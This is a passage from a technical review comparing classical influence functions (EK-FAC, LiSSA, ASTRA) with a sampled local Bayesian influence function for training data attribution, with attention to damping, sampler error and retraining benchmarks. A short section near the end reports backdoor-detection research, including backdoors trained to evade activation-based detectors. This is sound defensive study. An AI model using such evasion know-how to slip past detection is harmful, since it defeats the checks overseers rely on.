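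The disagreement therefore depends largely on where training ends. If networks usually stop in smooth valleys with a clear gap between flat and curved directions, the pseudo-inverse is well justified and the missing part is small. The Bayesian approach gives more weight to the crossings. In the models that Yamada and Watanabe solved, the posterior concentrates at the crossing as data accumulate, though only logarithmically. There is no obvious reason why an optimizer would also end up there, and the concrete test is too small to show what happens in large networks.

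## Computing the two estimates for large networks

In the examples so far, the Hessian was small enough to invert by hand. For a large network, nobody can compute either estimate exactly. The classical formula requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per parameter, and the Bayesian formula requires samples from a distribution over the same parameters. The usual approximations introduce errors, some of which act like extra damping.

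### Solving for one vector at a time

The ResNet-9 image classifier that Kreer and colleagues used has 1,972,792 parameters, which is few by current standards, but its Hessian has almost four trillion entries and would take up about 16 terabytes. The Hessian of the 52-billion-parameter language model that Grosse and colleagues studied would take up about ten billion terabytes.

The classical formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, known as an inverse-Hessian-vector product. With damping, this is the vector x that solves

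(H/n + λI) x = ∇φ.

Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without building the matrix, because the product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along that vector. Each multiplication takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Once x is found, its dot product with a training example's gradient, times −1/n, gives that example's influence on φ. A user therefore solves for x once per query rather than once per training example.

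Koh and Liang found x with an iterative solver called LiSSA, which repeats the update

x ← x − α[(H/n + λI) x − ∇φ],

estimating the matrix product from a small random batch each time. The step size α has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress in shallow ones slow. If the largest eigenvalue is 1,000, α can be at most about 0.001. In a direction where h + λ is 0.01, each step then removes only one part in 100,000 of the remaining error. In practice the solver often needs thousands of iterations, and it has to start again for every query. Wang and colleagues also found the results very sensitive to α, whose best value was 1 for one data set and 0.01 for another.

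### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues avoided the iteration by replacing the matrix with one that is easy to invert. They started from the Gauss-Newton matrix G. For the standard losses of classifiers and language models, G is an average of outer products of gradients when the labels are sampled from the model's own predictions, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to estimate it.

G is as large as H, so it must be simplified further. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block of G per layer. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights, so its block has (MP)² entries. The gradient for each weight is the activation at its input multiplied by the loss gradient at its output, so each entry of the block is the average of a product of two activations and two output gradients.

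An older method, K-FAC, treats the activations and the output gradients as independent. The average that defines the block then becomes the Kronecker product of an M-by-M matrix A, built from the activations, and a P-by-P matrix S, built from the output gradients. In this product, each entry of A multiplies a full copy of S. With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the block has a trillion entries, while A and S together have two million.

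Each eigenvector of the Kronecker product combines one eigenvector of A with one of S, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. This eigenvalue can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, and its activation and output gradient are both 1 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is ½, but K-FAC gives ½ × ½ = ¼. If they are instead 1 on opposite halves of the examples, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gives ¼. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the measured average of the squared gradient along that eigenvector. This corrects both cases, although in a larger layer the eigenvectors may also be wrong.

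Damping is simple once the eigenvalues are known. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. In a transformer, a layer applies the same weights to every token, so its gradient is a sum over tokens. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, but measured the eigenvalues from the full sums. They also treated the attention weights as fixed and computed influence only through the layers that process each token separately.

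For networks of up to 810 million parameters, EK-FAC and LiSSA did about equally well when judged against the proximal Bregman response function, and both did better than plain dot products of gradients.

Even with EK-FAC, the gradient of every candidate training sequence must still be computed. For a whole pretraining corpus, this would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat it for each query. Grosse and colleagues processed many queries together so that they could reuse each training gradient for all of them. To fit the query vectors in memory, they compressed each weight matrix's part of x to rank 32, with negligible error. For some queries, they searched only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes less compute, but it can miss the thematic links that make influence in large models interesting.

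### What each approximation costs

A more accurate inverse might not improve attribution, since the influence function only roughly predicts the effect of retraining. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the depth, width and length of training. For each setting they retrained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data, and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

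More accurate matrices generally gave higher scores. Hong and colleagues then went from the exact Hessian to K-FAC one approximation at a time. The table shows each step's share of the total error in the inverse and of the total drop in the LDS for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

| Approximation added | Error, 10 epochs | Fall in LDS, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Fall in LDS, 1,000 epochs |
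|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton in place of the Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| No curvature between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Kronecker eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Kronecker eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The size of an error does not reliably predict its effect on attribution. After 1,000 epochs, the Kronecker eigenvectors added about half of the error but accounted for only 9% of the fall in the LDS, while ignoring curvature between layers added 8% of the error and accounted for 47% of the fall. EK-FAC avoids the last step, so the missing curvature between layers would be its main problem in this network.

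These proportions may not hold for larger networks. Hong and colleagues discarded every eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude instead of using damping. Strong damping would probably shrink the differences between the methods, because it makes the matrices more alike.

Wang and colleagues correct EK-FAC's structural errors with an algorithm called ASTRA. It uses the same kind of update as LiSSA but multiplies each step by the damped EK-FAC inverse:

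x ← x − α (G_EK + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI) x − ∇φ],

where G_EK is the EK-FAC approximation to G. If G_EK were exact, a single step with α = 1 would give the answer. As it is roughly right, the steep and shallow directions converge at similar rates. The algorithm starts from the EK-FAC solution and usually converges in fewer than 200 iterations. The same α of 0.01 worked in all four tests of convergence speed.

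For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues used seven combinations of data and network, from small regression tasks to GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on 4,656 sequences. They retrained between 1,000 and 10,000 models per task and measured the LDS on 100 random halves of each data set. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every case when both used the same damping. Scores from a single model often reached an LDS of about 0.5, and averaging scores over models trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6.

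The largest gain was for a ResNet-9 trained on 3,072 images, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Averaging may account for some of that difference. A large gain on this network is plausible because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, such as that gradients at different places in an image are uncorrelated. At least with EK-FAC, therefore, part of the disagreement between influence functions and retraining comes from the solver.

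### Sampling the localized posterior

Kreer and colleagues estimate the local BIF with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which turns gradient descent into a sampler by adding noise. They run C separate chains, each starting at the trained parameters w*. A chain repeats these steps T times:

1. Run the network on all the training examples and queries of interest, and record their losses.
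2. Pick a random minibatch of m training examples, average their loss gradients and multiply by nβ.
3. Add γ(w − w*), the gradient of the localizing penalty.
4. Move the parameters against this sum, multiplied by ε/2, where ε is the step size.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to every parameter.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to the update

w ← w − (ε/2) [(nβ/m) Σ_k ∇l_k(w) + γ(w − w*)] + N(0, ε),

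with the sum taken over the minibatch. Without the noise, this would be ordinary gradient descent on the penalized loss, and the chain would stay near w*. The noise pushes the parameters away, and the gradients bring them back. With very small steps, a long chain visits each region in proportion to its probability under the localized posterior.

Suppose a chain is at w = 3.5 for the observations 1, 2 and 6, with γ = 3, β = 1 and w* = 3. If the minibatch contains all three observations, the loss gradient and the penalty gradient are both 1.5. With ε = 0.1, the chain moves 0.15 to the left and then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32.

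After the last chain, the algorithm subtracts each example's average loss over all CT draws from its losses and computes the negative of the sample covariance for every pair. Some runs also discard the early draws (burn-in).

The recorded losses serve the same purpose as the gradients in the classical formula. If a loss is nearly linear over the region, its change at each draw is approximately the dot product of the example's gradient with a random displacement. The ResNet-9 run used four chains of 100 draws, so 400 of these changes replace each example's gradient, which has almost two million components.

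Step 1 needs only forward passes, which Kreer and colleagues run in large batches, separate from the minibatches in step 2. Measuring losses takes most of the computation. With 47,500 training images and 10,000 queries, 400 draws require 23 million forward passes, while the parameter updates process only about 410,000 images.

A language model's forward pass yields a separate loss for each token, so using loss covariances to estimate influence between pairs of tokens takes few additional passes. Two sequences of 150 tokens give more than 22,000 pairs. EK-FAC software usually reports the influence of each training token on a whole query, because a naive calculation for every pair of tokens would need far too much memory. With either method, the score describes the effect of changing the weight on predicting a token, not of deleting the token, which would also change the context for later tokens.

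Kreer and colleagues sampled only some of the weights in their language models and held the rest fixed. In most of those experiments they sampled only the attention weights, and in the scaling comparison they also sampled the layers that process tokens separately. Fixing a weight is like giving it an infinite γ, so the leading term of the BIF uses only the part of the Hessian for the sampled weights. Grosse and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores only for the layers that process tokens separately. Those scores and a BIF that samples only attention weights cover different parts of the network, so they could disagree even if both were exact.

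### A short chain adds damping

Every chain starts at w* and needs time to spread out. In a direction where the loss is flat, each update multiplies the displacement from w* by 1 − εγ/2 and adds noise, so the effect of the starting point fades over about 2/(εγ) steps. We calculated this time from the settings that Kreer and colleagues list.

| Run | Steps to relax in a flat direction | Steps discarded | Draws per chain |
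|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ImageNet | 20 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Language model, main run | 360 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Scaling across language models | 1,300 | 0 | 500 |
| Retraining, ResNet-9 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Retraining, language model | 20 | 150 | 300 |

The ResNet-9 chains ran for about five times their relaxation time, but the scaling chains stopped well before reaching theirs. The noise adds ε to the variance at every step, so if the penalty has had no time to act, the variance in a flat direction averages about εT/2 over T draws. This corresponds to a precision of 2/(εT), so a short chain has roughly the same effect as adding 2/(εT) to γ, or 2/(εTnβ) to λ. Stopping a classical solver after J steps similarly adds implicit damping of 1/(αJ).

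For the scaling run, the addition is 800, compared with a stated γ of 300. Subtracting the average over only four chains removes a little more variance, leaving about a quarter of the localized posterior's variance. The effective λ is therefore about 40 instead of the 10 implied by the stated settings. For the ResNet-9 run, the same calculation gives about 59 instead of 50.

When λ is already large enough that the scores resemble gradient similarity, raising it from 10 to 40 may barely change the ranking. The effect matters more when localization is weak. With the scaling run's step size and chain length but γ = 1, the effective γ in flat directions would still be above 800, so a reader could infer almost nothing about the damping from the stated value.

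These figures are for plain SGLD. Kreer and colleagues report better results over a wider range of settings with preconditioned versions, which adapt each parameter's step size to its recent gradients. Parameters with small gradients take larger steps, so flat directions could relax much sooner than the table indicates.

### Step size, minibatches and the number of draws

Larger steps would shorten the relaxation time, but they distort the distribution. In a direction where the localized posterior has precision p = nβh + γ, the long-run variance of the chain is

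1/p × 1/(1 − εp/4),

which is too large by the second factor. In the example with three observations, p is 6 and the variance is 18% too large at ε = 0.1. If εp reaches 4, the chain diverges. For the ResNet-9 run, the excess is less than 3% in a flat direction, and divergence would require a mean-loss curvature of almost 2,000.

Minibatches also add noise. If the chain in the example uses one random observation per step, the scaled loss gradient at w = 3 is 6, 3 or −9, depending on the observation. Multiplied by ε/2, this gradient has a variance of 0.105, slightly more than the 0.1 variance of the noise the sampler injects. The chain's long-run variance rises to 0.40, when it should be 0.17. Reducing ε to 0.01 would make the variance of the minibatch noise about a tenth of that of the injected noise, but the chain would need ten times as many steps to relax.

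The minibatch noise is ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m) times the injected noise, where σ² is the variance of the example gradients in a given direction. The ratio is about 0.0001σ² for the ResNet-9 run and 0.0125σ² for the main language-model run, so a direction with σ² = 80 in the language model would receive twice the intended noise. Gradients usually vary most in steep directions, and when a model is correct, σ² equals the curvature. Short chains also make the variance too small in shallow directions. Both errors give steep directions more weight relative to shallow ones than the localized posterior would.

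Successive draws also resemble each other, so the number of draws overstates the amount of information. If flat directions dominate, about 20 steps of the ResNet-9 chains are equivalent to one independent draw for estimating a covariance. The run's 400 draws would then be equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and two unrelated images would typically show a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative. The ImageNet run, with 15 chains of 1,000 draws, would reduce this to about 0.04. Individual scores from a short run are therefore unreliable unless the correlation is strong.

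### Do the chains reach their target?

There is little direct evidence on this point. Kreer and colleagues warn that the standard convergence guarantees for SGLD may not hold for neural networks, citing Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland's 2025 benchmark for local posterior sampling. For their own check, they varied the image classifier's settings, with nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000. When they discarded the first 100 steps, the LDS stayed stable as long as the recorded losses had levelled off. For a small language model, the LDS depended strongly on the settings.

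A level loss curve is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the sampler has converged. The loss responds mainly to the steep directions, which relax first, so it can level off while the chain is still spreading along the flat directions. Stable scores are reassuring for a user who cares only about the ranking, but many different distributions could produce similar rankings. A more direct test would be to run the sampler on a model whose loss covariances are known exactly, or to compare chains of very different lengths with everything else fixed.

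### Time and memory

The table compares the resources the two estimates need as the problem grows. Here d is the number of parameters, n the number of training examples to score, q the number of queries, N the total number of draws and N_fit the number of examples used to fit EK-FAC. The sums run over layers.

| | EK-FAC | Local BIF |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | N_fit d + Σ(M³ + P³) | None, apart from tuning |
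| Scoring | nqd | N(n + q)d |
| Extra memory | Σ(M² + P² + MP) | N(n + q) |
| Layers covered | Linear and convolutional | Any differentiable layer |

ASTRA needs the same computation and memory as EK-FAC, plus a few hundred iterations per query. EK-FAC takes about three times as much memory as the weights for a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and more than five times as much for a layer with four times as many inputs as outputs, or the reverse. For the BIF, the 23 million losses from the ResNet-9 run would take up about 92 megabytes.

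Kreer and colleagues conclude that classical methods suit large numbers of queries, because all the queries share one fit, while the BIF suits few queries or attribution by token. This advice is sound for an efficient implementation. With the query batching of Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC needs only about n + q gradients, and the remaining dot products take far less compute than passes through the network. The scoring formulas seem to favor the BIF for many queries, since with 400 draws and a large training set, N(n + q) is smaller than nq once there are more than about 400 queries. However, the EK-FAC formula, nq, assumes that the software recomputes every training gradient for each query.

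The BIF has the clearest advantage when there are few training examples to score. In the scaling comparison, Kreer and colleagues used the BIF to score 400 sequences against 18 queries with 2,000 draws, which takes about 840,000 forward passes. Before scoring with EK-FAC, they fitted it on a million examples. Much of the BIF's advantage there depends on that choice of N_fit and on chains too short to relax under plain SGLD.

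### Errors in the definition and in the computation

Some choices change which quantity is estimated. These include λ on the classical side, γ and β on the Bayesian side, and the set of weights that may vary on both. Replacing H/n with G also changes the quantity, because G is exact for the proximal Bregman response function. Hong and colleagues found that this replacement lowered the LDS after only ten epochs. That drop reflects the difference between two targets rather than numerical error, so more computation would not remove it.

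Other errors make the computed number differ from the quantity it is meant to estimate. EK-FAC's errors come mainly from ignoring curvature between layers and from assuming a Kronecker structure. Fitting it on more data doesn't remove them, but ASTRA's iterations do. Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF estimator as unbiased in principle and improving with more draws, which is true with a perfect sampler. With SGLD at a fixed step size ε, longer chains remove only the random error and the extra damping. The distortions from large steps and minibatches remain unless the user reduces ε, which requires even longer chains.

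A user can tell the two kinds of error apart by halving ε and running each chain for four times as many steps, with γ and β fixed. If the scores change by more than they vary between repeated runs, the original scores depended on the sampler as well as the network.

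## How closely the estimates agree in experiments

The most common way to judge influence scores is to retrain the model on different data and check the predictions. Kreer and colleagues did this for the local BIF and for EK-FAC, using an image classifier and a small language model. The two methods did about equally well on the classifier, and EK-FAC did better on the language model. The two estimates had very different damping, so these results are limited evidence about the theory.

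### What the linear datamodeling score measures

The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted losses and the losses measured after retraining on random subsets of the training data, averaged over queries. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' influence scores.

The LDS depends only on ranks, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it. It therefore can't detect scores that are uniformly several times too large or too small, like those in the quartic example.

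The predictions are sums, so they can't express interactions between training examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data, in which the outcome is 1 if a subset contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, all four groups should get the same score. The subsets {1, 2} and {1, 3} then get the same prediction, although their outcomes are 0 and 1. The "higher-order" effects that Kreer and colleagues attribute to the BIF come from the curvature of the losses in parameter space, not from interactions between training examples, and they can change the score of a single example.

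The damped influence function describes a penalized minimum near the trained parameters, and the local BIF describes an average over their neighbourhood. Both differ from what the LDS measures, which usually involves training from scratch on perhaps half of the data. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to do well if stochastic gradient training approximates Bayesian inference, but that hypothesis is about the whole posterior, and the local BIF covers only the surroundings of one network.

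Randomness in training also lowers the score. If a model's loss varies between runs on the same subset, even a perfect prediction of the average loss will correlate imperfectly with a single run. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the ratio of this noise to the variance caused by the choice of subset. With R retrainings per subset, the noise multiplies an ordinary correlation by 1/√(1 + ratio/R). We calculated the last two columns with this formula. They give the highest score that can be expected, even from a perfect method.

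| Model and data | Noise ratio | Ceiling, one retraining | Ceiling, five retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For the image classifier, noise alone would roughly halve an LDS based on one retraining per subset. Vary and colleagues show that two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it.

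### ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Kreer and colleagues set aside 2,500 training images for a warm-up phase and trained their two-million-parameter ResNet-9 on the rest. They varied the number of training images they scored and used all the test images as queries. To measure the LDS, they retrained the network 100 times on random subsets containing 10% to 70% of the scored images. They repeated the whole procedure with five different seeds.

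The BIF and EK-FAC had similar scores throughout. The BIF did better when the set of scored images was small. EK-FAC did slightly better when the set was large, but that difference was within the margin of error. Both consistently beat plain gradient similarity and TRAK, a method that compares randomly compressed gradients after correcting for their covariance. TRAK normally averages over several trained models, but here it had only one.

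The scores varied widely between seeds, but within a seed the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity agreed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effects of training examples. The agreement within seeds also suggests that most of the variation came from something the methods shared, such as the trained network or the retrained ones, rather than from the sampler. If so, comparing the methods within each seed would detect differences between them more easily than comparing their averages and standard errors.

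Their formula for the LDS differs from the standard one. It correlates predictions and losses across the queries for each subset, then averages over subsets. Suppose that one test image has a loss of about 0.1 after any retraining and another has a loss of about 2. A method gets a perfect score on this pair by always predicting a higher number for the second image, even if it has no information about which training images matter. A method that ranks the subsets perfectly for each image could still score badly, because influence scores predict changes in loss and leave out how hard each image is. If the code follows the formula, these results aren't comparable with LDS values from other papers, and the noise ceilings above don't apply to them. The BIF and EK-FAC could still be compared with each other, but the comparison would partly measure something other than how well they rank subsets.

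The retrained networks also trained very little. The network under study trained for eight epochs and the retrained ones for only one, with batches of 1,024 images. One epoch on 70% of the full training set is therefore about 33 gradient steps. Kreer and colleagues' sweep of sampler settings included retraining on 1% of the data, which is 475 images, less than one batch.

Such a short run resembles strong damping, which would favour the BIF's settings over EK-FAC's, especially on small subsets. This could explain why the BIF did better on those subsets. But plain gradient similarity is the limit of strong damping, so it should also have done well, and it didn't. Kreer and colleagues find it "tempting" to credit the BIF's sensitivity to higher-order effects, but say they can't rule out EK-FAC's approximation errors or a more mundane difference between the methods.

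### Fine-tuning a small language model

The language-model test used Pythia-14M, the smallest of the open Pythia models. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned it for one epoch on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, and measured the loss on 256 other sequences. Over 100 runs, the LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.110 for the BIF. The standard deviations were between 0.109 and 0.125, about as large as the gaps between the BIF and the other two methods. But if they describe the spread over the 100 runs, the standard error of each mean is only about 0.01, and the BIF's lower score is a real difference.

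The BIF's 0.110 was also the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Choosing the setting with the highest LDS tends to inflate a method's score, so the gap may be somewhat larger than it looks.

EK-FAC's small lead over gradient similarity is not unusual. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two often perform about equally well in fine-tuning, although gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method in their own pretraining experiments. Half of the 4,096 sequences makes only eight batches of 256, so the curvature has just eight steps in which to affect how the parameters change, which is little time.

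Kreer and colleagues attribute the BIF's result to sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. This explanation has some merit. The BIF's settings imply damping so strong that its leading term should be close to gradient similarity, at least if most of the network's curvature is well below the damping. A perfect sampler should then have scored near 0.198. The run collected 1,200 draws, but at the stated step size these are equivalent to only about 60 independent draws, so unrelated sequences would typically show a correlation of about 0.13. If the errors in different scores were independent and the LDS were the standard one, this noise would lower the score from 0.198 to 0.110 when the true correlations are typically about 0.09, which seems quite possible. Ten times as many chains would cut the noise to 0.04, and the LDS should then rise.

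But the low LDS could also arise because the sampler moved only the attention weights, while fine-tuning changed every parameter. Computing gradient similarity from the attention weights alone would be a quick check. If its LDS also fell to about 0.11, sampling error would not be the cause.

The neighbourhood may also have been too wide. The optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so eight steps at 0.00003 move a weight by at most about 0.0002. With γ = 50,000, the localized posterior allows each weight a standard deviation of up to 0.0045, about twenty times that distance. Losses that are nearly linear over the distance fine-tuning covers may be strongly curved over the distance the sampler covers. The higher-order terms would then make the predictions worse, and improving the sampler would not help. Raising γ and nβ by the same factor would narrow the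 distribution without changing the damping, which would help distinguish this explanation from the other two.

### Which examples the methods pick

Kreer and colleagues also compared the training images that each method ranked as most influential for Inception-v1, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet. For a photograph of a terrier, the top-ranked images under both methods were other terriers. In three of the four examples shown, both methods ranked the same training image first.

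This kind of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, used the same loss correlations to map how Inception-v1 groups images. They found that images with the same label often correlate simply because noise in the last layer's weights raises or lowers their losses together. Ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover every label. They note that gradient methods have similar problems, so two attribution methods could both match a terrier to other terriers without detecting anything the network learned.

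The two estimates sometimes have opposite signs. For a photograph of a lemon, training images of oranges had a negative influence under the BIF, which means they helped, but a positive influence under EK-FAC. A similar reversal occurred for a sea bird. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both signs are right at different resolutions, because an orange helps the network recognize fruit in general but makes it harder to tell lemons from oranges.

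Damping alone could produce such a reversal. Suppose one direction in parameter space affects all fruit and has curvature 10, while another separates lemons from oranges and has curvature 0.1. Let the lemon's gradient have components 3 and 1 in these directions, and the orange's 3 and −1. Without damping, the influence is −(0.9 − 10) = 9.1, omitting the factor 1/n, so the orange harms the lemon. With λ = 100, the value implied by the BIF's settings for this network, the influence is −0.07, so the orange helps. EK-FAC stores the eigenvalues separately from λ, so it would be easy to recompute its scores at λ = 100 and check whether the oranges' scores change sign.

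Adam and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied only γ. An image's closest neighbours tended to share its colours at low γ and to belong to related categories at high γ. The whole correlation matrix hardly changed once γ was above roughly 1,000. The damped formula predicts such a plateau, because correlations stop depending on λ once λ is far above the curvature. However, they found that the sampler converged faster at high γ, which would also make the results more stable.

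The language comparison used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a query from Grosse and colleagues in which an assistant describes its objective function. The training sequences that each method ranked highest had no obvious connection to the query. The BIF's top sequences mostly shared tokens with it, such as full stops and forms of the word "service". There were only 400 candidate sequences, so there may have been no better matches. Repeating EK-FAC with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably because it fits the curvature to randomly sampled labels. The BIF's results were more consistent.

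### Running times

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF in the ResNet-9 experiment, where fitting the curvature takes little time. For the largest Pythia models that Kreer and colleagues timed, the BIF was about a hundred times faster, and the two methods had the same peak GPU memory. Both ran on four A100 GPUs. EK-FAC's stored factors for the 2.8-billion-parameter model took up 41 gigabytes on disk.

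The hundredfold difference comes mostly from the time spent fitting EK-FAC, which is done only once. Accuracy was not checked, because retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute. Pythia-14M is the only language model with accuracy figures for both methods, and the BIF's LDS there was half of EK-FAC's. If closing that gap required more draws, the BIF would lose part of its speed advantage.

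The covariance method takes longer with more images. Adam and colleagues used 7,500 draws to compute the correlations among 10,000 ImageNet images, which took three hours on four A100s.

### Other uses of loss covariances

The most developed application so far is in security. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses the BIF to detect inputs that a network processes abnormally. The user needs the trained network and a small set of trusted inputs, but no training data. For each new input, the method treats the network's answer as the correct label and correlates the resulting loss with the losses on the trusted inputs. A low average correlation suggests that the network computed its answer differently than it does for the trusted inputs.

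On a benchmark of seven backdoor attacks and four image data sets, the method averaged an effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random backdoored input as more suspicious than a random normal one) was consistently above 0.98. It also worked on models that an attacker had trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that use internal activations. The results for adversarial and unfamiliar images are more preliminary.

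Adam and colleagues used the diagonal of the matrix, which holds the variance of each loss, to find memorized images. They gave 1,000 ImageNet training images wrong labels, and the loss variance separated these from the others with an AUROC of 0.958. On average, the variance was 2.14 for mislabelled images and 1.11 for normal ones. Lee and colleagues, who tracked influence during training, found that correlations were more stable than covariances.

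None of this requires the BIF to differ from the damped formula, so EK-FAC scores at the same damping would be a natural control.

It is also possible to get loss covariances without a sampler. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, fine-tune many copies of a model, each on an objective that adds random multiples of the training examples' gradients, and take the covariance of the losses across the copies. To leading order, each copy moves by the inverse Hessian times a random mixture of gradients. The covariance is therefore proportional to

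∇l_jᵀ J⁻¹ I J⁻¹ ∇l_i,

which contains the sandwich covariance from the large-data theory. It is proportional to the classical formula if I = J, as in a correct model with plenty of data.

With a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the method's LDS was comparable to EK-FAC's and in some cases higher. Pan and colleagues also found that correlations did better than covariances. The LDS results are encouraging for covariance methods generally, because they suggest that losses recorded at many parameter settings can contain about as much information as EK-FAC extracts from gradients. But they don't validate the local BIF's sampler, because the copies come from an optimizer.

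The quantity being attributed can matter as much as the attribution method. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave wrong labels to a fifth of a classifier's training images and used several attribution methods to find the mislabeled ones. With a classical inverse-Hessian estimate, replacing the loss on trusted images with the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one raised average precision from 0.535 to 0.587. With TracIn, which adds up gradient products over training checkpoints, replacing the loss with the right answer's raw output raised it from 0.349 to 0.602. The classical and Bayesian formulas both accept any smooth φ, but comparisons between them have mostly used the loss.

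### A test at equal damping

In the ResNet-9 test, EK-FAC was almost undamped, while the BIF's settings implied a λ of 50. The theory doesn't predict that these two estimates would agree, even if both were computed exactly.

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on images of clothing, for which they could compute the estimates accurately. The ranking from the inverse Hessian was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a single gradient step. Damping interpolates between these two extremes, so both rankings were correct measures of different quantities.

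Similar LDS values also do not show that two methods agree. If two predictions each have a correlation of 0.5 with the retrained losses, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.5 to 1. Even at 0.9 each, it could be as low as 0.62. Comparing the two sets of scores directly would be more informative, and recomputing EK-FAC at λ = 50 would remove the most obvious difference between them.

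EK-FAC's errors would remain, so a proper test needs a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. A digit classifier with 12,500 parameters would do, since its Hessian takes only 1.25 gigabytes. The network should have smooth activations and train to a true minimum, so that the localized posterior doesn't drift. The experimenter would choose γ and β and compute the damped influence function at λ = γ/(nβ). They would then estimate the local BIF with a sampler that corrects for the error from its step size, running the chains until they agree with one another.

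Increasing both γ and β tenfold leaves λ unchanged, and the theory predicts that the relative difference between the two sets of scores will then shrink about tenfold. If it doesn't, that would suggest a problem with the sampler or a nearby solution with lower loss. After verifying the sampler, the experimenter could weaken the localization until the two rankings differ, then retrain to test whether the higher-order terms improve or worsen the predictions.

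None of the studies above matched the damping of the two estimates, and there may be no published test that did. Lee and colleagues came closest with their small linear network, but they chose the damping of the classical estimate separately.
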